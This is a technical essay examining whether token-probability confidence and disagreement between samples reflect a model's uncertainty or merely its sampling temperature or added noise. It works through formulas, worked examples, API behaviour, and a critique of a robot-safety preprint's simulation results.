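# Do token confidence and disagreement between samples show a model's uncertainty, or only its sampling temperature?

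## The two signals and what they might measure

A policy is a model that maps what it observes to a probability distribution over actions or text. A program then samples the output from that distribution. Chatbots and many robot controllers work this way. Sampling produces two kinds of measurement that take little work to collect. Token confidence is any summary of the probabilities the model gave to its own output. Sample disagreement is how much several outputs for the same input differ. Engineers use both to decide when to trust an output and when to stop and ask a person.

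Suppose a robot arm has to lift a carton off a table. Its policy samples eight candidate movements with the same approach and grip, differing by only a few millimetres. A scoring program picks the best one, and an operator has to decide whether to let the arm move. The agreement between the candidates does not guarantee safety, because all eight could squeeze the carton too hard. In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) studied systems of this kind and pointed out that they execute the best candidate even when every candidate is unsafe.

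### From logits to movements

At each step a language model computes one number, a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws a token in those proportions, appends it to the text and runs the model again. (Most systems first divide the logits by a temperature, which changes all of these probabilities.)

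A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor actions. Many VLAs have logits because they output actions as tokens, as a language model does with text. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides each dimension of the action into 256 bins, gives each bin its own token by overwriting the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary, and trains the model to predict the next token as usual. One time step takes seven such tokens, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025): three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) calls binning the most common way to represent actions in these models.

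Robot policies usually predict a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, looks again and predicts a new one. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) built a policy around chunks because small errors compound, each one carrying the robot a little further from the situations in its training data.

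Some VLAs have no action tokens. *Pri4R* (2026) describes two such designs. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor of OpenVLA, computes the numbers in a chunk directly by regression, so it has no token probabilities. The π series uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into an action. SmolVLA, a small model of the same type, turns noise into a chunk of 50 actions in ten steps. A flow-matching policy has no token confidence in any direct sense, but its samples can disagree because different starting noise can give different actions. A pure regression policy has neither signal, because it produces the same output for the same input unless someone adds noise from outside.

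### The usual formulas

*SAFE* (2025), which compares ways of detecting robot failures, took several of its formulas from work on language models. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) presents the formulas used for language models. In the table, m is the number of tokens in the output, p_i is the probability of the i-th token drawn, and K is the number of samples. For every measure, a higher value is meant as a stronger warning.

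| Signal | Formula | What it summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum negative log-probability | largest value of −log p_i | the least likely token in the output |
| Mean negative log-probability | −(1/m) Σ_i log p_i | the average token |
| Sequence negative log-probability | −Σ_i log p_i | the output as a whole |
| Token entropy | H_i = −Σ_v p_i(v) log p_i(v), then the maximum or mean over i | how flat the distribution was before each draw |
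| Total variance of actions | trace of the covariance matrix of the K sampled actions | physical distance between samples |
| Cluster entropy | −Σ_c q_c log q_c, where q_c is the share of samples in group c | how evenly samples fall into groups |
| Mean dissimilarity | (1/K) Σ_k (1 − g_k), where g_k, from 0 to 1, is the similarity of sample k to the chosen output | how isolated the chosen output is |

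The maximum and mean negative log-probability can differ widely for the same output. Suppose that six of the seven tokens for a time step have probability 0.95 and the gripper token has 0.2. The maximum is 1.61 (in natural logarithms), but the mean is only 0.27 because it includes the six high-probability tokens. The mean can therefore hide doubt about whether to open the gripper.

Entropy, unlike negative log-probability, does not depend on which token the program draws. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83. The negative log-probability is 0.41 if the program draws the most likely token and 2.41 if it draws the least likely one.

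When samples fall into groups, their variance can change with the distance between the groups while their cluster entropy stays the same. If five of ten sampled hand positions are at one point and the other five are at a point 8 cm away, the total variance is 16 cm² (dividing by K). If the two points are only 4 cm apart, the variance falls to 4 cm², although the samples are still split evenly between two positions. The cluster entropy is 0.69 in both cases. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) scores sampled actions by their entropy because some tasks allow several good movements.

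For text, the simplest version of the mean dissimilarity sets g_k to 1 when two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise. The result is one minus the share of samples that match the chosen answer, so seven matches out of ten give 0.3. This requires a way to judge whether two answers mean the same, and Vashurin and colleagues used a separate sentence-comparison model for that.

A robot run has many steps, so a method must also combine their scores into one. *SAFE* takes the highest score reached so far. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) includes a running average of token probabilities among its baselines. A brief spike raises the maximum for the rest of the run but may barely change the average.

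### Three things a signal could track

When people call a model "uncertain" they may mean any of three quantities.

- The spread of behaviour is the variety of outcomes from rerunning the policy on the same input at its deployed settings.
- The chance of failure is the probability that this particular output leads to a wrong answer, a failed task or some harm.
- Model uncertainty is uncertainty due to limited training data, which shows as disagreement between plausible versions of the model. The literature also calls it epistemic uncertainty.

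Samples can disagree even when all of them would succeed. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, collected 100 demonstrations of a robot picking up a mug by the rim and 100 by the handle, from the same starting states. A policy that has learned both grasps will produce samples that head for different parts of the mug. This disagreement is large and accurately reflects what the robot might do next, but either grasp lifts the mug. An operator who stopped the arm whenever samples disagreed would stop it here unnecessarily.

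The opposite case is a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia twenty times, and it always answers "Sydney" with a token probability close to one. Both signals correctly show that the answers don't vary, but they give no warning that the answer is wrong, and they mislead anyone who takes agreement for truth.

Model uncertainty needs a little algebra. Write θ for one plausible version of the model, meaning one setting of its parameters that fits the training data. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the standard split of the variance of an action a:

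Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a given θ)] + Var_θ[E(a given θ)]

The first term, called aleatoric, averages the spread of actions within each version. Ideally, it reflects randomness or ambiguity in the task itself. The second term, called epistemic, measures how far the versions' average actions lie from one another. A deployed system has only one θ, so drawing a thousand samples from it lets us estimate Var(a given θ) well for that version, but not the second term.

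Suppose there are two possible movements, coded as −1 and +1. If every version of the policy picks each movement half the time, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. If half of the versions always pick −1 and the other half always pick +1, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, but samples from a single version disagree strongly in the first case and never in the second.

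Something close to the second case happens with real training runs. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies to push a T-shaped block round by 180 degrees, where clockwise and counterclockwise work equally well. They split every training batch evenly between the two directions and varied only the random seed. Eight of the ten policies each turned the block in the same direction in all 50 of its test runs, and that direction depended on the seed. The policies performed well, covering about 95% of the target on average. So samples from one policy agreed, retrained versions disagreed, and failure was rare. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a policy may fail if something blocks its preferred direction, but they tested only scenes where both directions were open.

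The usual way to measure model uncertainty is to check how much retrained models disagree. Their disagreement is evidence of too little data, but accidents of training can also produce it. In this example, the policies' disagreement did not come from a lack of data in the ordinary sense, since more demonstrations with the same balance would still not favor one direction.

A policy can also succeed where it has little training data. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) built detectors that respond when an input looks unlike a policy's training demonstrations. Mild noise on the camera images raised the wrist-camera detector's score, but the robot's success rate did not drop. They also hold that single-model entropy, by design, cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. The two may still correlate, for instance if a policy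 spreads its actions more widely in situations it has rarely seen, but this has to be tested because the entropy formula does not guarantee it.

The spread of actions also differs from the spread of outcomes. After contact and replanning, two nearly identical action chunks can end with the object held in one run and on the floor in the other. Keller and colleagues ran each of their policies three times from each of 50 starting states in ten simulated household tasks. At a middle stage of training, 44% of the variance in success was between repeated runs from the same starting state. A score based only on the starting state cannot predict that part of the variance. At best, it can give a probability of failure.

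### How to grade a signal

Researchers report mostly three measures.

Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical order), with 0 for no relation. If four tasks have warning scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0 and failure rates of 5%, 10%, 40% and 45%, the correlation is 1, even though the points do not lie on a straight line. Swapping the last two failure rates lowers it to 0.8.

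AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. If two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successful runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC can overstate how useful a signal is when the test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose task A fails in nine of ten runs and task B in one of ten. A signal that depends only on the task, with a value of 1 for A and 0 for B, reaches an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish failed runs of a task from successful ones. Its within-task AUROC, which compares failed and successful runs only when they come from the same task and the same model, is 0.5. The within-task figure is the relevant one for an operator who already knows that task A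 is hard.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of success. A model that attaches 90% confidence to a hundred answers is calibrated at that level if about 90 are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving all of a calibrated model's confidence values leaves its AUROC unchanged but ruins its calibration. A program that answers "70%" to everything, on tasks that succeed 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated overall but cannot tell which runs are more likely to succeed. The robot literature also uses the word more loosely. Keller and colleagues use "task-level calibration" to mean a correlation between average uncertainty and success, and they note that it does not yield calibrated failure probabilities.

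### Why people want these signals

The alternatives need more data or computation. A learned predictor is a small model trained to predict failure, and someone has to collect labelled outcomes to train it. The real-robot experiments in *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, or 780 labelled runs. An ensemble, which is several separately trained copies of the policy, estimates model uncertainty more directly, but *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes ensembles as often impractical for large VLAs. Keller and colleagues put the initial training of one extra copy of SmolVLA, a small model, at about four GPU-hours.

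Token confidence comes from a single pass that the system has to make anyway, and it needs no labels, further training or second model. Sample disagreement doesn't need these either. Vashurin and colleagues point out that, for language models, it also works without access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

Singh and colleagues call both signals "free", but disagreement requires extra computation unless the system already draws several samples for another purpose. *SAFE* found that drawing ten samples instead of one on a single graphics card made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST, a variant that outputs its actions as tokens, 2.21 times slower. That may be too slow for a robot that must react in real time, though drawing the extra samples still takes far less computation than training another policy.

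For robot policies, question answering and multi-step agents, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how closely each signal tracks each of the three targets, and how much of its variation comes instead from a sampling setting that an engineer chose.

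## How temperature enters both signals

For models that output tokens, the sampling setting with the most direct effect on both signals is the temperature, T. The program divides every logit by T before it applies the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T = 1 gives the plain softmax. Lowering T widens the gaps between logits and gives the most likely token more of the probability, while raising T narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) describe the same operation without logits, as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The full set of probabilities at T = 1 is therefore enough to calculate the distribution at any other temperature.

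Entropy rises with T, and the proof is short. Write β for 1/T and Z for Σ_j exp(βz_j). Then log p_i = βz_i − log Z, and the entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i = log Z − β E[z]

where E[z] is the average logit under the sampling distribution. Differentiating log Z with respect to β gives E[z], and differentiating E[z] gives Var(z), the variance of the logits under that distribution. So dH/dβ = −β Var(z). Since dβ/dT = −1/T²,

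dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

This variance is positive unless all logits are equal, so raising T raises the entropy of practically every next-token distribution, whether or not the model is likely to be right. The size of the increase depends on the logits, so the same change in T adds different amounts of entropy for different inputs.

The earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 shows the scale of the effect. The last column is the simplest form of sample disagreement, the chance that two independent draws give different tokens, which is 1 − Σ_i p_i². (The worked numbers here and below are illustrative calculations from the formula, not measurements of any model.)

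| T | Probability of the top token | Entropy (nats) | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.61 |

Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long output. Suppose that at every step the model has two options with logits of 4 and 0, whatever it has produced before. At T = 1 it picks the likelier one 98% of the time. Two seven-token robot actions then match exactly in 78% of cases, but two fifty-token texts match in only 17%. At T = 0.5 these match rates rise to 99.5% and 97%. Grouping texts by meaning reduces the effect, because many of the differing texts will mean the same thing.

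### Raw and processed log-probabilities

A program can compute a token's log-probability from the logits before dividing them by T, usually called the raw value, or after, usually called the processed value. At T = 0.5, the top token in the example has a raw log-probability of −0.41 and a processed one of −0.14. The raw value describes the model at T = 1, while the processed value describes the distribution from which the program drew the token.

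Whether an engineer receives raw or temperature-scaled values depends on the software. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) built a detector of false answers from the average entropy of the tokens in a single output. They report that vLLM, a program for running language models, and the OpenAI API typically return raw values regardless of the sampling temperature.

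According to the official vLLM guide, the current version, V1, returns raw log-probabilities by default, calculated before temperature and any cut-offs are applied. An engineer can change the logprobs-mode setting to return processed values, which include both. The guide lists the raw default as a change from the previous version, V0. Two teams could therefore run the same model at the same temperature, record "log-probability" from the same program, and get different numbers.

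A simple way to check whether log-probabilities are raw or processed is to request the same first token at two temperatures and compare the gap between the log-probabilities of two listed candidates. A raw gap equals the difference between the two logits, so it stays the same apart from rounding. A processed gap equals that difference divided by T, so it doubles when T falls from 1 to 0.5. Multiplying a processed gap from old logs by T recovers the raw gap, if someone recorded T.

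The effect of temperature also depends on any cut-off used in sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Programs usually apply the temperature first, so T also affects how many tokens survive a top-p cut. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and p = 0.9, the cut removes the third token at T = 1 but keeps it at T = 2. Changing only T may therefore bring a new option into the samples.

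Services that do return log-probabilities often return them for only a few candidates per token. Moslonka and colleagues give a limit of 20 for the OpenAI API in 2025. Such limits lose little information for ordinary text at T = 1. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, they found that the ten most likely candidates left out less than 0.01% of the probability for the median token. By their formula, the missing entropy is then at most about 0.002 bits if sampling is restricted to the 50 most likely tokens. More is lost when the distribution is flatter, as it is for processed values at a high T.

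### Why raw values still depend on temperature

Using raw log-probabilities removes only some of the effects of temperature (T). Moslonka and colleagues argue that raw log-probabilities keep an entropy score stable even when the user samples at a low temperature. This is true of the entropy at one position after a fixed text, because T does not appear in the calculation. But T still affects the log-probability of the sampled token, because it influences which token is drawn.

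The average raw log-probability of a drawn token is E[z] − log Z₁, where E[z] is the average logit at the sampling temperature and Z₁ is the value of Z at T = 1. Only E[z] changes with T. As shown above, its derivative with respect to 1/T is Var(z), so the average raw log-probability falls as T rises. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the average negative raw log-probability is 0.56 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.09 at T = 2. Its minimum is 0.41, when the program always takes the top token, and it approaches 1.41 at very high temperatures.

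So raw values respond to T, but differently from processed ones. The average processed value is the entropy in the table, which ranges from 0.44 to 1.02. Raw and processed values agree only at T = 1.

Raw entropy avoids this effect at the first token, but at later tokens it depends on which tokens the program has already drawn. Suppose the first token is either X or Y, with logits of 2 and 0. After X the next token is nearly certain, with a raw entropy of 0.1, and after Y it is much less certain, with a raw entropy of 1.0. The program draws Y 2% of the time at T = 0.5, 12% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2. The average raw entropy of the second token is then 0.12, 0.21 and 0.34. This average could instead fall as temperature rises if the unlikely first token left only one way to continue.

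Moslonka and colleagues acknowledge that T determines which path the generated text takes. But in the set-up they describe, the models sampled at T = 1 from the 50 most likely tokens. Raw and processed values then differ only because the other tokens are excluded, so the set-up cannot show how stable the score is at lower temperatures.

An engineer can feed a given answer back through the model and record the raw log-probability of each token without sampling. These values do not depend on the temperature at which the system runs, so they do not indicate how varied its outputs will be at that temperature.

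### When temperature changes the ranking

If changing T only multiplied all of a signal's scores by the same positive factor, it would matter little for detecting failures. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and an engineer could set a new threshold after each change of T.

Changing T sometimes leaves the ranking of inputs by disagreement unchanged. When every input has just two possible tokens, disagreement depends only on the gap between their logits divided by T, so samples disagree more on the input with the smaller gap at any temperature. The ranking also stays the same for robot actions whose distributions over bins are close to bell curves, because dividing the logits by T multiplies each curve's variance by T. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5, for example, halves the variance for every input.

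The order of two inputs can change when their distributions have different shapes. Suppose input A has two tokens with logits of 1 and 0, and input B has one token with a logit of 5 and a hundred tokens with a logit of 0.

| | Chance that two draws differ, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Entropy, T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Input B | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2.53 | 0.05 |

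At T = 1, input B looks more uncertain than input A on both measures. At T = 0.5, B looks almost certain, and A looks more uncertain. The ranking by disagreement reverses at about T = 0.83. If the answer to A is wrong and the answer to B is right, disagreement ranks the pair correctly at T = 0.5 and incorrectly at T = 1.

This is because B's uncertainty is spread over a long tail of tokens. Each of its hundred minor tokens has a probability of only 0.4% at T = 1, but together they have 40%. Lowering T to 0.5 greatly shrinks each of them relative to the top token. A has a single rival token with a probability of 27%, which shrinks much less.

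Verine and colleagues point out that most tokens are unacceptable at most positions in a text, yet the softmax gives every token some probability. They analyse an artificial vocabulary of 100 tokens, of which 20 are valid, with a model that puts 15% of its probability on the other 80 at T = 1. By the temperature formula, that share rises to 46% at T = 2 and falls to 0.8% at T = 0.5. Real vocabularies are much larger, so unlikely tokens matter in practice too. In their analysis, raising the temperature at first makes the samples cover more of the valid possibilities, but beyond some point coverage declines, usually ending below its level at T = 1. Disagreement between samples at a high temperature can thus come largely from tokens that make no sense in context, so it need not mean that the model has several plausible answers.

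Suppose a single token decides whether a robot reaches for the rim of a mug or its handle. If the two options have equal logits, the split is 50–50 at every temperature above zero, so lowering the temperature does not remove the disagreement. If the split is 60–40 at T = 1, it becomes 69–31 at T = 0.5 and 98–2 at T = 0.1. A slight preference at T = 1 can therefore look like near-certainty in samples drawn at a low temperature.

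Measuring disagreement at low temperatures also requires more samples. At T = 0.5, ten draws for input A all agree 28% of the time, compared with 4% at T = 1. For input B at T = 0.5, all ten agree 96% of the time. A system that takes ten samples at a low temperature will therefore measure zero disagreement for many inputs and cannot rank them by disagreement.

### Temperature zero

Logits can't be divided by zero, so programs handle T = 0 by always taking the token with the highest logit. In theory the output is then deterministic, and sample disagreement is zero for all inputs. Processed log-probabilities also become uninformative, because the chosen token's probability tends to one as T approaches zero (if there is no exact tie). Raw log-probabilities still vary between inputs. The top token's negative raw log-probability is 0.31 for input A and 0.52 for input B. A system that runs at T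 = 0 can therefore have usable token confidence but no usable sample disagreement.

Repeated runs at T = 0 can still differ. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a third-party guide for developers, reports Anthropic's statement that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its models.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Language models often run at much lower precision. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. A server that handles many requests together may group them differently each time, and on some systems this changes the order of addition inside the model.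 The change usually has no visible effect, but if the two highest logits are almost equal, it can swap their order, and everything the model writes from that token on may differ.

This leftover disagreement is a poor substitute for sampling. It appears only where the top two tokens are nearly tied, and it also depends on the hardware and other traffic at the time. Input A, where the second token has a probability of 27% at T = 1, would normally show none of it. Anyone interpreting small differences between samples at a low temperature should first measure how often the same server gives different outputs at T = 0.

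### Which services still offer these numbers

Engineers who run an open-weight model themselves can set any temperature and record raw or processed values, as vLLM allows, but commercial services increasingly let users do neither.

Anthropic has largely withdrawn the temperature setting. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's service call Claude models. Through this interface, Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1, and the interface lowers higher values to 1, so T = 1 is the only setting left. Claude Opus 4.8 also returns an error for any non-default top-p or top-k value. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for two models launched in November 2026, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Some older models are more permissive. A November entry in Anthropic's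 *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mentions requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature, which implies that this model still accepts them.

The compatibility interface also ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty. It gives one output per request, so collecting ten samples takes ten requests. On the newest Claude models, users of this interface can still measure disagreement, but only at T = 1, and they cannot measure token confidence.

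The evidence about which settings OpenAI's newest models accept comes mostly from users and resellers. A table compiled by developers in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's forum, indicates that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally don't accept sampling parameters. It lists GPT-5.2 as an exception when its reasoning effort is set to "none". *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's official page for its flagship model, lists effort levels from "low" to "max" but not "none". The reseller APIYI tested Astra and found that it rejects requests that set a temperature. Another reseller, EvoLink, warns that support for temperature and log-probabilities varies between GPT models.

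According to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, the OpenAI-compatible interface for Google's Gemini models did not yet support log-probabilities. The reply does not cover Google's own interface, and Google may have changed the compatible one since.

A fixed temperature helps anyone who monitors disagreement, because nobody can change T by accident and shift all the scores. But Claude Fable 5.2 also has an effort parameter that controls how deeply the model reasons before it answers, which could make the final answers more or less varied. The default is "high" on Fable 5.2 and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer who switches between them without setting the effort changes both the model and the effort level.

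### How much of the signal is temperature?

Calculating what share of a signal's variation comes from T and what share from the input would tell us little, because the shares depend on which temperatures are included. For the four disagreement values for inputs A and B, a standard analysis of variance attributes 77% of the variation to temperature, 0.3% to the input and 23% to their interaction, which makes the input seem almost irrelevant. Yet at either temperature alone, T = 0.5 or T = 1, the whole difference between the two values comes from the input.

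The percentages depend on which temperatures the analyst included. A wider range would usually give T a larger share of the variation, and a single temperature gives it none. The choice of temperatures also matters when data from several of them are pooled to test a signal. Each signal depends on both the input and T, so it can reflect uncertainty and temperature at once. Most deployed systems hold T fixed, so the remaining variation comes from the inputs and from chance in a limited number of draws.

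The purpose of a signal determines whether its dependence on T is a flaw. A signal for the spread of behaviour should change with T, because that spread is defined at the deployed settings. Raw entropy fails as such a signal because it ranks input B above input A at every temperature, although a system running at T = 0.5 varies far more on A.

Changing T leaves the training data, weights and input the same, but it can change the measured model uncertainty. In the example of two movements coded as −1 and +1, suppose half of the plausible versions of a policy favour −1 and half favour +1, each by a logit gap of 2. The total variance is 1 at every temperature, but T changes how it divides between spread within each version and disagreement between the versions' average actions, which represents model uncertainty. At T = 0.5, the spread within each version is 0.07 and the disagreement between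 versions is 0.93. At T = 2, the figures are 0.79 and 0.21. As T rises, samples from the one deployed version disagree more, while the versions' average actions move closer together. An operator who took the growing disagreement between samples as growing model uncertainty would therefore have the direction wrong.

The chance of failure has no fixed relation to temperature. A higher temperature may cause some errors by drawing unlikely tokens, but it may also reveal uncertainty that a lower temperature hides. We therefore need labelled outcomes to tell which temperature makes the signals better at predicting failure.

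## When the disagreement comes from added noise

Temperature changes how a policy samples from its own distribution. Engineers can also create varied candidates by adding random noise to an action after the policy has produced it. A pure regression policy such as OpenVLA-OFT needs something like this to give a scoring program more than one candidate to choose from. The noisy candidates differ from each other, and the usual formulas can compute a disagreement score from them.

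Singh and colleagues tested what that number tracks, but only in simulation. Their paper is a preprint that apparently has not yet been peer reviewed.

### The experiment

The main policy was OpenVLA-OFT, and the tasks came from LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm. The main set had ten tasks in which the arm picks up and moves groceries such as milk, butter or ketchup. At each decision the policy produced a base chunk a_0 of 56 numbers, or eight time steps of seven numbers each. A program then made eight candidates (K = 8):

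a_k = a_0 + σξ_k

Here ξ_k is a fresh list of 56 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the injected noise. The values of σ were 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20.

Singh and colleagues compared three scores. Confidence was the log-probability of the chosen candidate under the policy's action distribution, normalised across the eight candidates. Disagreement was the largest distance between any two candidates, summed over time steps. The third score came from a small network they trained to recognise safety violations from image features, the robot's state, the candidate, the base chunk and the task's identity.

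A violation meant that the contact force exceeded a limit for that task. Each limit was the 99th percentile of the peak forces in 50 replayed expert demonstrations of the task, plus 10 newtons, with a minimum of 50 newtons. This gave 50 newtons for cream cheese and 260 for butter. A flat limit of 50 newtons would have counted 92% of the expert butter demonstrations as violations. With the task-specific limits, the overall violation rate was 8.6%. A violation therefore indicates unusually high force for the task, which does not necessarily mean damage or a failed task. The policy failed about 32% of its attempts, but the preprint does not report how well the signals correlated with those failures.

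| Score | Spearman correlation with σ | Spearman correlation with violations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.981 | −0.053 |
| Disagreement | 0.984 | −0.007 |
| Learned predictor | 0.143 | −0.380 |

When π0-FAST replaced OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest correlation between a free signal and σ was again 0.984, and the strongest with violations was −0.041. Singh and colleagues conclude that the free signals measure the perturbation and not the policy's uncertainty. They did not measure that uncertainty separately, for instance with retrained copies of the policy, so they support only by argument the claim that the signals don't measure it.

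The main experiment by Singh and colleagues may not have involved temperature at all. They attribute the level of difficulty of its task set, "libero_object_temp_x0.1", to temperature scaling. But the instructions for *hf libero pro*, a software package for a harder version of LIBERO called LIBERO-PRO, list "libero_object_temp" among temporary evaluation tasks. *RageVLA* (2026) also describes LIBERO-PRO tests that move objects by a distance given in undefined "units", with OpenVLA failing beyond 0.2. So "temp" may be short for "temporary", and "x0.1" may stand for a small displacement of the objects.

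### Why disagreement had to follow σ

The high correlation between disagreement and σ follows from the way the program made the candidates. Subtract one candidate from another:

a_j − a_k = σ(ξ_j − ξ_k)

The base chunk a_0 is the only part of a candidate that depends on the camera images and the instruction, and it cancels when one candidate is subtracted from another. Every distance between candidates is therefore σ times a quantity that depends only on the random draws. That quantity has the same distribution for every scene, every task and every policy that outputs 56 numbers.

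The disagreement also varies little when σ is fixed. For two candidates, the distance summed over eight time steps averages 28.9σ, with a standard deviation of 2.8σ. That is 4.3 ± 0.4 at σ = 0.15 and 5.8 ± 0.6 at σ = 0.20. The largest of the 28 distances between eight candidates varies proportionally less. Sorting decisions by disagreement is therefore almost the same as sorting them by σ. Random numbers alone could produce this correlation, so finding it again with π0-FAST adds no evidence about how VLAs behave.

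The one exception is when the software clips actions to an allowed range, which brings candidates near the limit closer together. Disagreement then gives a little information about where a_0 lies, but not about whether a_0 is a good action.

The correlation is below 1 because σ has only five values. Decisions with the same σ tie and share an average rank, while their disagreement scores all differ. In a large sample with m equally common noise levels, the variance of the tied ranks is 1 − 1/m² times that of untied ranks, and the highest possible Spearman correlation is the square root of that factor. For five levels, the maximum is √(1 − 1/25), or 0.980, so the reported values are about as high as they could be.

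They are even slightly too high, and the preprint's description of the calculation does not explain why. It reports the correlations as medians over "cells" but does not define the term. There are 1,250 decisions in 250 cells, or five per cell, which would fit one decision at each noise level. But a Spearman correlation between two sets of five untied values can only be a multiple of 0.1, so no single cell can yield 0.981. This does not affect the link between disagreement and σ, which follows from the formula. The correlations with violations do not follow from a formula, so how Singh and colleagues combined the data matters there.

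### Confidence under a distribution of fixed width

OpenVLA-OFT has no token probabilities, so computing a candidate's log-probability requires assuming a distribution around the action values. Singh and colleagues do not say which distribution they used.

The simplest choice is a normal distribution centred on a_0 with the same fixed width w in every dimension. The negative log-probability of a candidate is then

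−log p(a_k) = C + ‖a_k − a_0‖² / (2w²) = C + σ²‖ξ_k‖² / (2w²)

where C depends only on w. The base chunk has cancelled again. Since ‖ξ_k‖² averages 56, the score averages C + 28σ²/w², whatever the robot sees. OpenVLA-OFT's training minimises absolute error, which would fit a distribution with a sharper peak (the Laplace distribution) better. With that choice the noise term grows with σ instead of σ², but it still contains nothing about the scene. Normalising across the eight candidates only compares one set of random draws with another.

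Log-probability falls as the noise grows, so the positive correlation of 0.981 suggests that Singh and colleagues reversed the sign of the log-probability. This would fit their convention that a lower score indicates greater safety.

The result would change if the width depended on the observation. A policy that predicted both an action and a width could assign a wide distribution to an unfamiliar scene, and the log-probability would then partly reflect the scene's unfamiliarity.

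### What remains at a fixed noise level

Most deployed systems would use one value of σ. The disagreement score then has the same distribution for safe and dangerous scenes, so its expected AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. The preprint pools the five noise levels and does not report correlations with violations at a fixed σ, which would have tested this directly.

Added noise can still help predict the outcome, because noise can itself cause a violation. A candidate far from a_0 may squeeze harder than a_0 would, and the confidence formula above measures that distance. Singh and colleagues say that σ is uncorrelated with violations, but they give no figure, and their tests with more noise suggest otherwise. With an abstention rule calibrated on noise levels up to 0.20, the violation rate among executed actions rose from 4.4% at σ = 0.20 to 11.2% at σ = 0.30, which is higher than the 8.6%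 they report without abstention. Enough noise apparently makes the arm less safe, although an operator who sets σ can know this without measuring disagreement.

The correlations with violations are easier to judge as AUROC values. When a fraction p of decisions are violations and no scores tie, the two measures are related by

correlation = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

With p = 8.6%, even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only 0.49. If Singh and colleagues pooled all decisions, the learned predictor's 0.380 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89. Confidence comes to 0.55 and disagreement to 0.51. (These conversions ignore the minus signs.)

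Much of the predictor's score may come from differences between tasks. The predictor takes the task's identity as an input, and the listed violation rates range from 0% for cream cheese to 16.3% for tomato sauce. With those rates, predicting from the task's identity alone would give an AUROC of about 0.82. Singh and colleagues report that better image features raised the AUROC within three difficult tasks by 0.08 to 0.13, which suggests that the predictor also learned something within tasks, but they do not give the resulting AUROCs.

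If each cell holds a single task, taking medians over cells would remove the differences between tasks. But the reported −0.380 does not fit such cells. Most of them would contain no violation, and a cell of five decisions with one violation can only give a correlation of 0, ±0.35 or ±0.71.

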